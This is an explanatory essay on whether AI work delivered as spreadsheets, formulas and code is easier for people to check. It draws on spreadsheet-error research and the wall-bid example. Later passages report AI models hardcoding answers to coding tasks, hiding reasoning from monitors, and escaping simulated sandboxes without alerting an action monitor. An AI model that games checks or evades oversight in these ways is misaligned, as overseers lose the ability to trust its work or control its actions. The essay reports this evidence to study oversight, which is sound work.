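# Does having AI models work in code, spreadsheets and formulas make them easier to oversee?

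## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now do calculations that people used to do themselves in office software, such as budgets, bids, forecasts, and analyses of sales or survey data. A model can deliver this work in two forms. A direct answer is a number or a passage of prose with no runnable record of how the model computed it. An inspectable artifact is a program, spreadsheet, formula or table that a person can open, read and usually run. Many of these artifacts come from agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, for instance by opening a workbook and writing formulas into it.

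People oversee this work when they look for the model's mistakes and correct them before anyone relies on the result. Unlike a direct answer, an inspectable artifact lets them see the steps behind the result, but it also gives them more to read. A large workbook can hold thousands of formulas, and a reviewer who finds the totals plausible may read none of them. So it is an open question whether people catch more of a model's errors when it works in code, spreadsheets and formulas, or whether the errors only move to places that reviewers check poorly.

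### Cells, formulas and a $576 wall

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. Columns have letters and rows have numbers, so B5 is the cell in column B, row 5. A cell can hold text, a typed number, or a formula, which begins with an equals sign and computes a value from other cells. The formula `=B5*B6` multiplies the value in B5 by the value in B6. "B5" and "B6" in the formula are cell references. They refer to places in the grid, so if someone changes the number in B5, the result changes too. The screen normally shows only the result. To see the formula, a reader has to click on the cell or switch to a view that displays formulas.

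A formula can refer to cells that contain other formulas. For example, a labour cost feeds a total cost, which feeds a price. This creates a chain of dependent cells, and a mistake near the start makes every later cell wrong, even if the later formulas are correct.

*Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili, 2026) tests an AI spreadsheet tool on the Wall Task, a paragraph-long exercise that researchers also use in experiments on spreadsheet errors. A contractor wants to bid on building a wall in either lava rock or brick. A crew of two will work three eight-hour days. Wages are $10 an hour per person and benefits add 20 percent, so each person costs $12 an hour. The labour cost is 2 × 3 × 8 × $12 = $576.

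A model could deliver that figure in any of these ways:

| Form | What the reader gets | What happens if the wage rises |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "The labour cost is $576." | The reader has to ask again |
| Hardcoded value | A cell labelled "Labor Cost" that contains the number 576 | The cell still shows 576 |
| Formula | The same cell containing `=B5*B6*B7*B8*B9`, with crew, hours, days, wage and benefits in five labelled cells | The cell recalculates |

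A hardcoded value is a number that someone typed or pasted into a cell or formula where a calculation or a reference to an input should be. On an ordinary screen it looks the same as a formula's result. Grossman and colleagues included "Use cell formulas" in their instructions to the tool they tried, but the first workbook it produced had all the right numbers and no formulas. Although that workbook was a spreadsheet file, it gave a reviewer only a direct answer laid out in a grid. The tool then offered to make the spreadsheet model dynamic. When they accepted, it built a sheet with every input in its own cell and a correct formula for every output.

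Now suppose whoever builds the sheet forgets that the crew has two people. The inputs listed are hours, days, wage and benefits, with no row for crew size. The formula becomes `=B5*B6*B7*B8`, and the labour cost comes out at 8 × 3 × $10 × 1.2 = $288.

That formula still looks correct. Every reference points to the right cell, every input matches the contractor's text, and the arithmetic is right. If the builder had entered the crew size but not used it, a reviewer could at least have found an input that no formula refers to. To see the problem, a reviewer has to compare the sheet with the specification, the statement of what the work is supposed to do. The contractor adds 30 percent to cost, so the error lowers the brick bid from $1,372.80 to $998.40, which is less than the $1,056 the job will actually cost.

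People do make this mistake. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that when participants left something out of the Wall Task, it was almost always the crew size, the number of days or the hours per day.

### Kinds of error, and how to count them

The usual names for spreadsheet errors come from a 1990s scheme, which *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) restates and revises. A mechanical error is a slip in carrying out a correct plan, such as a typing mistake or a reference to the wrong cell. If the labour formula used the price of lava rock ($3) instead of the benefits multiplier (1.2), it would give $1,440. A logic error is a formula that does what its author meant but rests on wrong mathematics or wrong knowledge of the subject. Someone who adds 20 cents to the hourly wage instead of 20 percent gets $489.60. An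 omission error is leaving out something the task required, such as the second worker. Panko notes that a reader is unlikely to detect such an omission from the spreadsheet alone.

Hardcoding differs slightly from these. The number 576 is correct when someone types it, so the bid is correct too. The bid becomes wrong later, when the wage changes but the cell still contains 576. The 2008 taxonomy therefore classifies hardcoding as a qualitative error, one that doesn't affect the present result, and calls it latent.

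This vocabulary was developed to explain human slips of the hand and lapses of memory, and a model that drops the crew size may do so for a quite different reason. Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Co-audit*, a Microsoft Research paper on tools that help users double-check AI output, warn that people and AI make different patterns of mistakes. The terms can still describe what is wrong in the finished sheet. Whether models make each kind of mistake as often as people do, and whether reviewers notice it as often in a model's work, are questions that each need their own evidence.

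Researchers count an error once, in the cell where it was first made. The missing worker makes five cells wrong (labour, two totals, two bids) but counts as one error. The cell error rate is the share of cells in which an error was first made. The faulty sheet has ten inputs and eight formulas, so its rate is 1 in 18, or about 6 percent.

The detection rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds. Remaining errors are those still in the artifact after review. If a sheet starts with N errors and the reviewer finds a share d of them and fixes each correctly, N × (1 − d) remain. For example, if a sheet has ten errors and the detection rate is 60 percent, four remain.

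In an experiment the researchers know the right answer and can count what the reviewers missed, but nobody knows the total number of errors in a workbook from real use. A reviewer who has fixed six errors cannot tell whether that was most of them. Panko points out that the total can be estimated statistically if several people check the same sheet. In the simplest version, if one reviewer finds six errors and another finds five, with three in common, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together they have found eight, so about two remain. The estimate is too low if some kinds of error, such as omissions, are much harder to spot than others.

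Experiments on review also differ in whether the errors are seeded, meaning that experimenters planted them, or natural, meaning that somebody made them while doing the task. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, explain that seeding can mislead because people who plant errors tend to choose simple, easily defined ones and may never think of the kinds that occur naturally. They point to two earlier tests of error-checking software whose planted errors included few omissions and few mistakes of subject knowledge. But their own participants, working on natural errors, did about as well as participants in seeded experiments, so seeding does not always make reviewers look better than they are.

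The same paper distinguishes between terms that are often used interchangeably in everyday speech. Inspection means systematically reading every formula or line to find errors. Testing means entering chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with known correct results. In an audit, in the strict sense, the auditor samples cases to judge how well a process is controlled and does not try to find every error. Software companies that call their workbooks "auditable" use the term more loosely to mean that a user can follow the calculation.

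### Four meanings of "easier to oversee"

The claim that a spreadsheet is easier to oversee than a bare number could mean that reviewers find more of the errors in it, that they spend less time per error found, that they are better at trusting the work when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong, or that fewer errors remain after the review. One of these can improve while another gets worse.

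In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, which Panko cites, people with more spreadsheet experience finished checking sooner and spent less time per error found, but they did not find more errors.

A more careful definition of confidence comes from *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which defines verifiability as the expected agreement between a person's judgment of an output and the truth about it. Suppose seven of ten workbooks are right. A reviewer who approves all ten agrees with the truth 70 percent of the time but catches no errors. A reviewer who approves the seven and distrusts the other three scores 100 percent, even without being able to say which formulas are wrong. So good judgment about whether to rely on a piece of work is useful even where the detection rate is poor, and a reviewer who approves everything can still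 get a respectable agreement score. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output because one checked it poorly or not at all.

Trust can also grow faster than accuracy. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that pauses at each step, shows the formula it used and lets the user correct it. They compared it with an ordinary agent in a study of 16 people. Participants met 53 percent of the task requirements with the stepwise agent and 50 percent with the ordinary one, and noticed 2.12 problems per session compared with 1.75. Those differences are small for a group that size, but participants consistently reported more trust in the stepwise agent, and one felt less need to be thorough as a result.

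The number of errors left after review depends on how many there were to begin with, and requiring an artifact can raise that number. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of ten errors leaves four, while one who catches 75 percent of twenty leaves five, so the work can end up worse even when the reviewer catches a larger share of the errors. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, measured something close to this on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. When the model (Gemini 3.5 Flash) gave the finished grid directly, it solved 93 of 120 puzzles. When it had to write a program that anyone could run against the examples, the best method solved 68. Checking programs against the examples also missed some wrong ones. For 27 of the 28 puzzles that the model solved only by direct answer,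 it had also written a program that reproduced every example but failed on the new grid. Grid puzzles are very different from budgets, and a computer did the checking here, not a person, but the result is enough to show that work can become easier to check while more of it is wrong.

### What people expect of inspectable artifacts

The companies that sell spreadsheet agents expect artifacts to make checking practical. In *Building Agent Mode in Excel*, a post on Microsoft's Excel blog, tmobrien (2025) describes workbooks that are "refreshable, auditable, and verifiable". The agent calculates in the cells and avoids hardcoded values so that users can trace formulas and look at intermediate results. tmobrien also concedes that many spreadsheet errors are silent, meaning that the formula returns a value and nothing looks wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations*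 (2026), about a product that has been generally available since May 2026, likewise argues that teams can trace assumptions, audit formulas and verify how the model reached its results because the calculations run in Excel. Both companies have a product to promote, but the reasoning does not depend on that, because a reader can question each term of `=B5*B6*B7*B8*B9` but could not do so if the cell held only the value 576.

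Grossman and colleagues are more cautious about this. Anyone with a little training can confirm that a sheet has labels, separate input cells and live formulas, but it is much harder to establish whether its calculations are accurate. They call this the "problem of confidence". It arises with a colleague's spreadsheet as much as with an AI model's.

Sabouri and colleagues expect people to review finished artifacts badly. By the time the user sees the workbook, the agent has made all its decisions, each building on the last, and the grid of values hides the logic that produced it. Oversight then depends entirely on "a single moment of inspection". They propose involving the user at each step while the agent works. Gordon and colleagues also worry that checking gets harder as models return longer tables and more code, but they hope to address this with better checking tools. Wang and colleagues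 point out that when the same AI writes both a program and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check them as well.

Panko holds that only systematic inspection and testing bring errors down to an acceptable level. He argues that people feel they are careful and that their checks work because they never learn about the errors they missed. He wants teams to inspect spreadsheets the way software firms inspect code, expects this to take 20 to 40 percent of the development effort, and would reject any other remedy that nobody has rigorously tested. He was writing about spreadsheets that people build. If his argument also applies to those that AI models build, live formulas help only a reviewer who reads all of them and checks them against a statement of what the sheet was supposed to do.

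## What a runnable artifact lets a reviewer check

Live formulas let a reviewer check a result in ways that a bare number does not. Suppose two models both price the brick wall at $2,496, but one sends only that figure and the other sends a workbook. The correct bid is $1,372.80, and the contractor, who has built walls before, suspects the price is too high.

If the contractor has only the figure, they have to ask again or work out the bid by hand. In the workbook, the bid cell refers to a total cost of $1,920, the sum of $480 for brick and $1,440 for labour. The labour formula multiplies crew, hours, days and wage by the price of lava rock instead of the benefits multiplier. The contractor can find the one wrong reference in a few clicks, and fixing it corrects every cell that depends on it.

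The contractor can also test the spreadsheet by changing an input. Raising the crew from two to three should raise the labour cost from $576 to $864. If the cost doesn't change, the contractor knows something is wrong without reading any formulas. The version that leaves out the second worker has no crew cell to change, so trying this test exposes the omission, but only if the contractor thinks to try it.

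The file also gives the same result for the same inputs, unless its formulas use random numbers, today's date or live data. A colleague who opens it next month can therefore check the same calculation that the contractor relied on. A model asked the same question again may work out its answer differently.

Finally, software can compare two versions of a workbook and list the cells that differ. If a model revises the bid by changing only `=B5*B6*B7*B8*B9` to `=B5*B6*B7*B8`, the reviewer has only one formula to check. If the model had instead given two direct answers, $1,372.80 and then $998.40, the reviewer would know that the bid changed but not why.

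These checks help only if the formulas actually produced the numbers, the reviewer knows what the sheet is supposed to do, and reading the sheet takes less work than redoing the calculation.

### Programs that produce the answer

Researchers first had models write programs mainly to get more accurate answers. In 2022 a common technique was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning in prose before it answers. Models often split a problem into the right steps and then got the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, therefore left the arithmetic to other software. The model reads the problem and writes a program, and a Python interpreter (the software that runs programs in the Python language) computes the answer. For the contractor's labour cost, the program could be:

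```
crew, days, hours = 2, 3, 8
wage, benefits = 10, 1.20
labour = crew * days * hours * wage * benefits
print(labour)
```

The interpreter prints 576.0, which the model never had to calculate. Across 13 mathematical, symbolic and algorithmic tasks, this method was more accurate than much larger models. Program-of-thoughts prompting, which Chen and colleagues introduced the same year, works in nearly the same way. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the main difference is that Chen and colleagues wrote prompts for each benchmark, while Gao and colleagues used generic ones.

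*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) argues that users who can see a model's assumptions and steps can spot its mistakes and decide for themselves whether the conclusion is justified. They can do this only if the steps they see are the ones that led to the answer, which is what "faithful" means in this literature.

Prose reasoning often fails that test. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning, or paraphrased it, to see whether the answers changed. The answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others. On most tasks, the reasoning of larger, more capable models was less faithful. If someone runs the same test on the program above by changing 1.20 to 1.30, the interpreter predictably prints 624.0.

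So the program has a tie to its result that prose lacks, but this doesn't make the program right. *Logic-LM* (2023) states the limit precisely. In that system a model translates a logic problem into a symbolic language and a solver derives the answer by fixed rules, so the visible steps are certain to be the ones behind the answer, provided that the model translated the problem correctly. The solver will work through a wrong formulation just as reliably. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about program-aided methods: errors in translating the problem into code pass through the interpreter unchecked. If the model leaves `crew` out of the program, the interpreter prints 288.0 every time. (A machine-checked proof has this limit too, since somebody still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted.)

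The method has spread widely since then. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its use in systems that write code to answer questions about images or turn instructions into control programs for robots, and in agents that write reusable tools for new tasks. OpenAI brought it to the general public in 2023 with Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT plugin. Spreadsheet agents now use it for office work.

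Accuracy was the original reason to have models work in code, but that reason has weakened. Models do arithmetic much better than they did in 2022, and on the grid puzzles that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues used, the model was less accurate when it had to write a program. Ease of checking is therefore a larger part of the case for runnable artifacts than it was at the start.

### Whether the artifact is the real computation

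In program-aided reasoning, the interpreter's output is the answer, so the program must have produced it. A finished file from an agent comes with no such guarantee. The agent can work out a total elsewhere and paste it in as a hardcoded value, or write a program that contains a stored answer instead of a method. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists hardcoded answers to programming tasks among the kinds of cheating it has seen from models. AISI does not necessarily use "cheating" to imply an intent to deceive, but it warns that such behaviour could mislead users when success is hard to verify.

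A reviewer can catch the simplest errors by changing an input and checking that the output changes. That test doesn't cover work the agent did before writing the formulas. Sabouri and colleagues describe a spreadsheet's artifact and its computation as the same object, unlike software, where the running application is separate from its code. But this holds only for work done in the cells. Suppose an agent cleans a sales table with a script, drops 40 rows it takes for duplicates, and builds live formulas on the rest. Every formula recalculates correctly, but the workbook contains no trace of the 40 rows.

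Microsoft introduced Excel's COPILOT function as a preview in August 2025. A user typed a formula containing an instruction and a cell range, such as `=COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100)`. Excel sent the instruction and the cells' contents to a language model and put the reply in the grid. The result could recalculate like that of any other formula, but a reviewer who clicked on the cell saw only the instruction and the range, with no calculation to check.

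In *Introducing Excel's New COPILOT Function*, an article for the accountancy body ICAEW, Bastick (2025) tested the function on a small forecast. The prompt gave first-year sales and annual growth rates for five products and asked for five years of figures. One cell showed 22,517 instead of 22,497, and every number in the final year was wrong. An error of less than a tenth of a percent is nearly impossible to notice by eye, and Bastick complained that the numbers "almost look right" while the calculations stay hidden.

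A native formula for the same job would have let a reviewer check the calculation. With a product's first-year sales in G13 and its growth rate in H13, the formula for fifth-year sales is `=G13*(1+H13)^4`. Writing 5 instead of 4 would have been a much bigger error than the model's, but a reviewer could have seen it in the formula.

Microsoft's support page, *COPILOT Function*, told users to choose native formulas such as SUM or AVERAGE for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility" and to avoid AI-generated outputs for financial reporting and legal documents. It also warned that results could change over time even with the same arguments. Users could keep a result from changing by copying it and pasting it back as a value, but this left a hardcoded number without even the prompt that produced it.

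Microsoft announced in *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) that it would withdraw the function, which never left preview, on 14 September 2026. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* urged users to convert their results to static values before then, so some workbooks presumably now contain model-generated numbers that look the same as numbers a person typed. Microsoft gave no technical reason, and Office Watch notes that an add-in called GPT for Excel offers similar functions and that Google is testing one in Sheets. Microsoft says that its spreadsheet agent, by contrast, creates content that behaves like native Excel formulas and objects.

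Office Watch did find one good use for the function, sorting messy customer feedback, which no ordinary formula can do. This shows a limit of the case for artifacts, because deciding whether a comment is a complaint takes judgment and leaves no calculation for a reviewer to trace. The reviewer has to read some of the comments and see whether they agree with how the function sorted them.

### Knowing what the work should do

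Even when the formulas do the actual computation, a reviewer needs something to compare them with. Gordon and colleagues define a mistake as any part of an AI response that doesn't match the user's intent. They say a person checking a response can accept it, find a mistake in it, or realise that the intent itself was wrong and needs to change. A reviewer who doesn't know the intent can check little more than whether the formulas are consistent with each other.

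The person who asked for the work may not have decided exactly what they want either. Before building their final agent, Sabouri and colleagues watched eight people use an early version to plan restocking for a food warehouse. Three of them struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions and usually began with broad requests that left out the assumptions and constraints. All eight wanted something like a "second pair of eyes" to help them see what to question. A formula for spare stock can't be right or wrong until someone has decided how much spare stock to hold.

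An artifact such as a spreadsheet can show users a decision they had not noticed, which helps even if they find no errors. When a row is labelled "safety stock, 10%", users can see that the order includes a safety margin and decide how large it should be. They could not see this margin in a direct answer such as "order 340 cases".

A reviewer who knows the intent also needs to know the subject. Gordon and colleagues cite Code Interpreter's score of 104 out of 116 on a data science exam, and a commentator who said the tool had made several logical mistakes that "only an expert could have caught". Those results date from 2023 and are weak evidence of how often current models go wrong. But a non-expert who reads a statistical program line by line still has trouble catching such mistakes, because every line can run correctly while the method is unsuitable for the data.

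### The cost of reading

A contractor could work out the wall bid by hand in about the time it takes to read the sheet's eight formulas. Reading saves more time when a formula repeats. If a column applies one calculation to 5,000 sales, the reviewer can read it once and have software confirm that the other 4,999 follow the same pattern.

The advantage shrinks again when the formulas differ. At half a minute each, 1,000 different formulas take more than eight hours to read, even if an agent wrote them in ten minutes. Panko's estimate that inspection should take 20 to 40 percent of the development effort assumes that a person did the developing. When an agent builds the spreadsheet faster, the reviewer still needs as long to read it, so checking can easily take many times longer than building.

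Spreadsheets make checking harder by showing results in place of formulas. Four of the eight people in the restocking study raised this problem, and clicking into every cell to see its formula was impractical across a large range. Code is visible as soon as someone opens it, but Gordon and colleagues point out that it may be far from obvious whether several hundred lines of data analysis in Python are correct.

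Sabouri and colleagues draw on work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. Overreliance falls when an explanation makes an answer easier to verify, but people accept what the AI gave them when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. On this account, adding formulas reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier for the person who has to do it. A workbook too long to read is not much easier to check than a bare number, and it may look more trustworthy.

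Whether the work is worth reading also depends on what it is for. Gordon and colleagues note that a formula error may do no harm in a quick exploratory analysis but can be catastrophic behind a major business decision. Reading is also more worthwhile when the work will be reused. A company that inspects a monthly budget model thoroughly in January can check just the new inputs and any changed formulas each month after that. A full inspection is harder to justify for a workbook that somebody will use once and delete.

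### What the cells leave out

A reviewer who knows the specification and reads every formula can still miss problems that left no mark on the sheet. For example, the cell for the benefits rate contains 20% whether the agent read the figure in the contractor's text, found it in last year's payroll file or guessed it. If the agent should have looked up a current rate and didn't, nothing in the sheet shows the omission.

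Misread requirements are also hard to see. The contractor adds 30 percent to cost, so the brick bid is $1,056 × 1.3 = $1,372.80. An agent might treat the 30 percent as a profit margin, a share of the final price, and calculate $1,056 / 0.7 = $1,508.57. Both formulas are valid and common ways to set a price. A reviewer can see from the sheet which one the agent used, but not that the instruction could be read another way.

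A finished workbook also doesn't show the options an agent considered and rejected. If the agent tried three ways of handling missing sales figures and kept the one that gave the smoothest forecast, a reviewer sees only one reasonable method. One participant in the restocking study complained that the agent did not explain why it had chosen a particular option when there were several.

A sheet where the agent lists its sources, assumptions and rejected alternatives is worth asking for, but running the workbook doesn't check it. If the sheet describes a lookup that never happened, every formula in the workbook still gives the same result. The sheet has the same weakness as any other written account a model gives of its own work.

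### Artifacts compared with written reasoning

Reviewers have mainly looked to models' written reasoning for what artifacts leave out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why that reasoning was worth reading. Most leading models are transformers, which can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing the next piece of text. For anything longer, a transformer has to write down intermediate results and read them back, using the text as working memory. Difficult reasoning therefore had to appear in words that people could read.

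OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. A workbook is an output, so this counts against relying only on artifacts.

By late 2026 the reasoning had become less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report AISI's pre-release tests of new models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They conclude that many of the properties that let overseers catch an agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

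*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), cites the report's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The earlier models that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

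In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that better base models and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps. They expect models to keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says it did not intend.

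For calculations, artifacts become more valuable as the model's written reasoning becomes sparser. A reviewer can read the steps in `=B5*B6*B7*B8*B9` and rerun the formula to confirm that they give the number in the cell, without relying on the model's account of its reasoning.

But an artifact can't replace the model's written reasoning. A line such as "no benefits rate for this year, so use last year's" would show a reviewer that the rate is a guess, whereas the spreadsheet cell shows only 20%. If models stop writing such lines, reviewers lose that information, however good the formulas are.

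AISI's tests also give a reason not to rely on a record of actions alone. Researchers told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can do) while a monitor looked only at their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Evading a monitor on instruction is very different from making an accidental mistake in a budget, so these results don't predict how many spreadsheet errors people will miss.

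The results on unwritten reasoning matter more directly for spreadsheets. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down depends less on a worksheet to get the contractor's bid right. It could work out $1,372.80 internally and enter the number in a neatly labelled cell. Such a model will include live formulas mostly because somebody asked for them, so the reviewer has to check that they are there.

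## How often people make errors in spreadsheets

Researchers have counted people's spreadsheet errors since the 1980s. In experiments, participants who build a spreadsheet from a written problem typically get between 1 and 6 percent of the cells wrong. Auditors who check workbooks that organisations already use usually report lower rates, but they miss some errors and disagree about what counts as one.

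### Building a sheet from a written problem

Panko compiled 14 experiments in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets for a variety of tasks. The mean cell error rate was 3.9 percent, or about one cell in 26.

Error rates vary widely around that mean. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, cite building experiments with rates from 2 to 17 percent. Some of the variation comes from differences in what researchers counted. The highest rates come from researchers who looked only at formulas linking one worksheet to another, which are probably harder to get right than the rest of a sheet. Three other experiments counted errors as people typed, before they could correct them, and found rates of 11 to 21 percent. Powell and colleagues warn against applying those figures to finished sheets, because people may correct many of the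 errors before they finish, just as typists correct many wrong keystrokes.

In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) wrote the Wall Task, the contractor's bid from the earlier examples, to answer the objection that people in this research may have made so many errors because the problems were hard or required accounting knowledge they lacked. The task needs almost no special knowledge. The wall is 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick, so it takes 240 cubic feet of material, at $2 per cubic foot for brick or $3 for lava rock. The rest of the problem covers the crew, hours, wages, benefits and a 30 percent markup.

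Seventy-two undergraduate business students took the task home in a sealed envelope and had 45 minutes to build the spreadsheet. They got full credit for a serious attempt, so they had little reason to cheat. Most rated the problem easy, and those who got it wrong found it no harder than those who got it right did.

Even so, 27 of the 72 sheets (38 percent) were wrong. The students made only 30 errors in total. Panko's model solution has 25 cells, so 72 sheets would have 1,800 cells, and 30 errors would be a cell error rate of 1.7 percent. Many students combined several steps in one cell, so their sheets had fewer cells than the model solution. Dividing by the number of cells they used would have given a higher rate.

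In eleven of the 30 errors, the student forgot that each crew has two people. Without these, the error rate would have been about 1.1 percent. Panko suspected that the long sentence describing the crews had overloaded the students' memory. If so, rewording it could have removed up to a third of the errors, so even a carefully measured rate depends partly on how the experimenter worded the problem.

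*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists later results from the same task. Panko and Sprague found a cell error rate of 2.2 percent among 102 undergraduates, 2.1 percent among 26 MBA students with little experience of building spreadsheets, and 1.1 percent among 17 MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience. The differences were not statistically significant, but only about four of the 17 experienced students produced an incorrect spreadsheet, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of experience. Studies of other kinds of work often find that experienced people make about half as many errors as beginners.

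Working in groups seems to help more. On a different task, Panko and Halverson found that 86 percent of people working alone built an incorrect spreadsheet, compared with 27 percent of groups of three. The cell error rate was 4.6 percent for individuals and 1.0 percent for groups, although there were only 15 groups.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to offices. In a paper published in *Software Engineering Methods in Spreadsheets* (Hermans, Paige and Sestoft, 2014), Panko complains that the experiments have used only a few tasks and relied too much on students. Powell and colleagues add that real workbooks are usually larger, take longer to build and stay in use. People find some errors while using a workbook, but they also add new ones when they change it.

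### Which errors people make

Three experiments sorted their errors into logic, mechanical and omission errors:

| Experiment | Task | Logic | Mechanical | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, 1996 | Wall Task | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Panko and Sprague, 1998 | Wall Task | 44% | 3% | 53% |
| Panko and Halverson, 2001 | Another task | 45% | 23% | 31% |

Logic errors make up a little under half of the total each time, while the shares of the other two types depend on the task. Counting omissions can also raise the error rate of a whole experiment. In a 1987 study by Brown and Gould, which Panko cites, 44 percent of the spreadsheets were wrong if omissions didn't count and 63 percent if they did.

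Logic and mechanical errors are harder to tell apart than the table suggests, because a finished sheet shows that a formula is wrong but not why. Panko allows that some of the logic errors in the 1996 experiment may have been slips. Typing mistakes were clearly rare, though. The students' sheets should have contained 864 numerical cells, and Panko found no mistyped numbers in them. A reviewer who mainly compared typed inputs with the contractor's text would therefore have found very little.

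### Errors in workbooks that organisations use

Panko's 2016 review also tabulates inspections of 85 working spreadsheets. Commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections, and inspectors spent several days on each spreadsheet. They found errors in 94 percent.

An earlier table, in Panko's 2000 paper, gives a very different total, with errors in 24 percent of 367 spreadsheets. Most of those files, 273 of them, came from one British tax study, whose inspectors recorded only errors large enough to change the tax due and found them in 11 percent of files. The accounting firm Coopers and Lybrand found that 91 percent of the spreadsheets it inspected had results off by at least 5 percent, and KPMG found "major errors" in the same share of its own sample. Panko considers the more recent inspections more thorough, but the choice of files and the threshold for an error also differed, so the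 jump from 11 to 91 percent can't be due to better methods alone.

A widely cited average cell error rate for working spreadsheets, 5.2 percent, is heavily skewed by one study. Of the 43 files it covers, 30 come from Lawrence and Lee's study of financial models for large projects. Powell and colleagues point out that the 6.9 percent reported there is the share of formulas about which auditors raised an issue with the developer. The auditors also reviewed first versions, which the developers went on to revise six times on average. The other 13 files average about 1.3 percent.

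Powell and his co-authors then did their own audits. In the first, they checked 50 working spreadsheets and found errors in 0.8 to 1.8 percent of formula cells, depending on how they defined an error. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) explains that they counted a cell as a "wrong result" if its value was incorrect and as "poor practice" if the value was right but the formula was risky. They also counted every cell that a mistake affected, which averaged about ten cells per mistake. Counting each mistake only once would give a rate of about 0.08 to 0.18 percent.

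That audit probably missed errors. The auditors couldn't ask the developers what a formula was for, and accepted suspicious formulas when they weren't sure. Aurigemma and Panko also note that they spent a mean of only 3.25 hours on each file, including the time to run error-checking software and record the results.

Powell, Lawson and Baker's next audit, reported in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), covered 25 workbooks from five organisations. Two researchers examined each workbook separately, then combined their findings and discussed them with the person who had built it. Of the 381 issues they raised, only 117 turned out to be errors. Counting issues as errors, as was done for most of the files behind the 5.2 percent average, can therefore overstate the error rate about threefold.

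Of the 117 errors, 47 had no effect on any result, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell held the same value as the right one. In the Wall Task, for example, a labour formula could use the wall's thickness (2 feet) instead of the crew size (2 people) and still give $576. The error would show only once someone changed one of those numbers.

Most of the other errors were small, with 47 of the 66 measurable changes below 10 percent. But four were over 100 percent, and the largest in dollars was more than $100 million. The researchers saw no sign that people took more care when more was at stake. For example, a staffing schedule for a medical practice was nearly perfect, while workbooks that a financial firm used to calculate billions in tax were hard to understand and full of errors.

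Nine of the 25 workbooks had no errors that the auditors could confirm, including all five from a small consulting firm. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) suggests that this firm must have used a serious software engineering process, with repeated checks by several people. This is a guess based on the results, because Powell and colleagues describe the firm's staff and culture but not how it checked its work.

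Even with the developers' help, the auditors could not check most of the input data, because nobody had recorded where it came from. They also couldn't tell from the workbook whether its builder had understood the problem. So "error-free" here means free of errors that someone can find in the sheet itself. The developers had volunteered and chosen which workbook to submit, so the sample may favour tidier files.

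Researchers still rely on these older studies. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) gives a cell error rate of roughly 1 to 5 percent, citing two publications from 2008.

### How small error rates add up

A cell error rate of 1 or 2 percent sounds harmless, but a total is only reliable if all the cells that feed it are right. Let *e* be the chance that a cell contains an error and *n* the number of cells that lead to the result. Each cell is right with probability 1 − *e*. If errors occur independently, all *n* cells are right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is:

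P = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

| Cell error rate | 10 cells | 25 cells | 100 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.9% | 33% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

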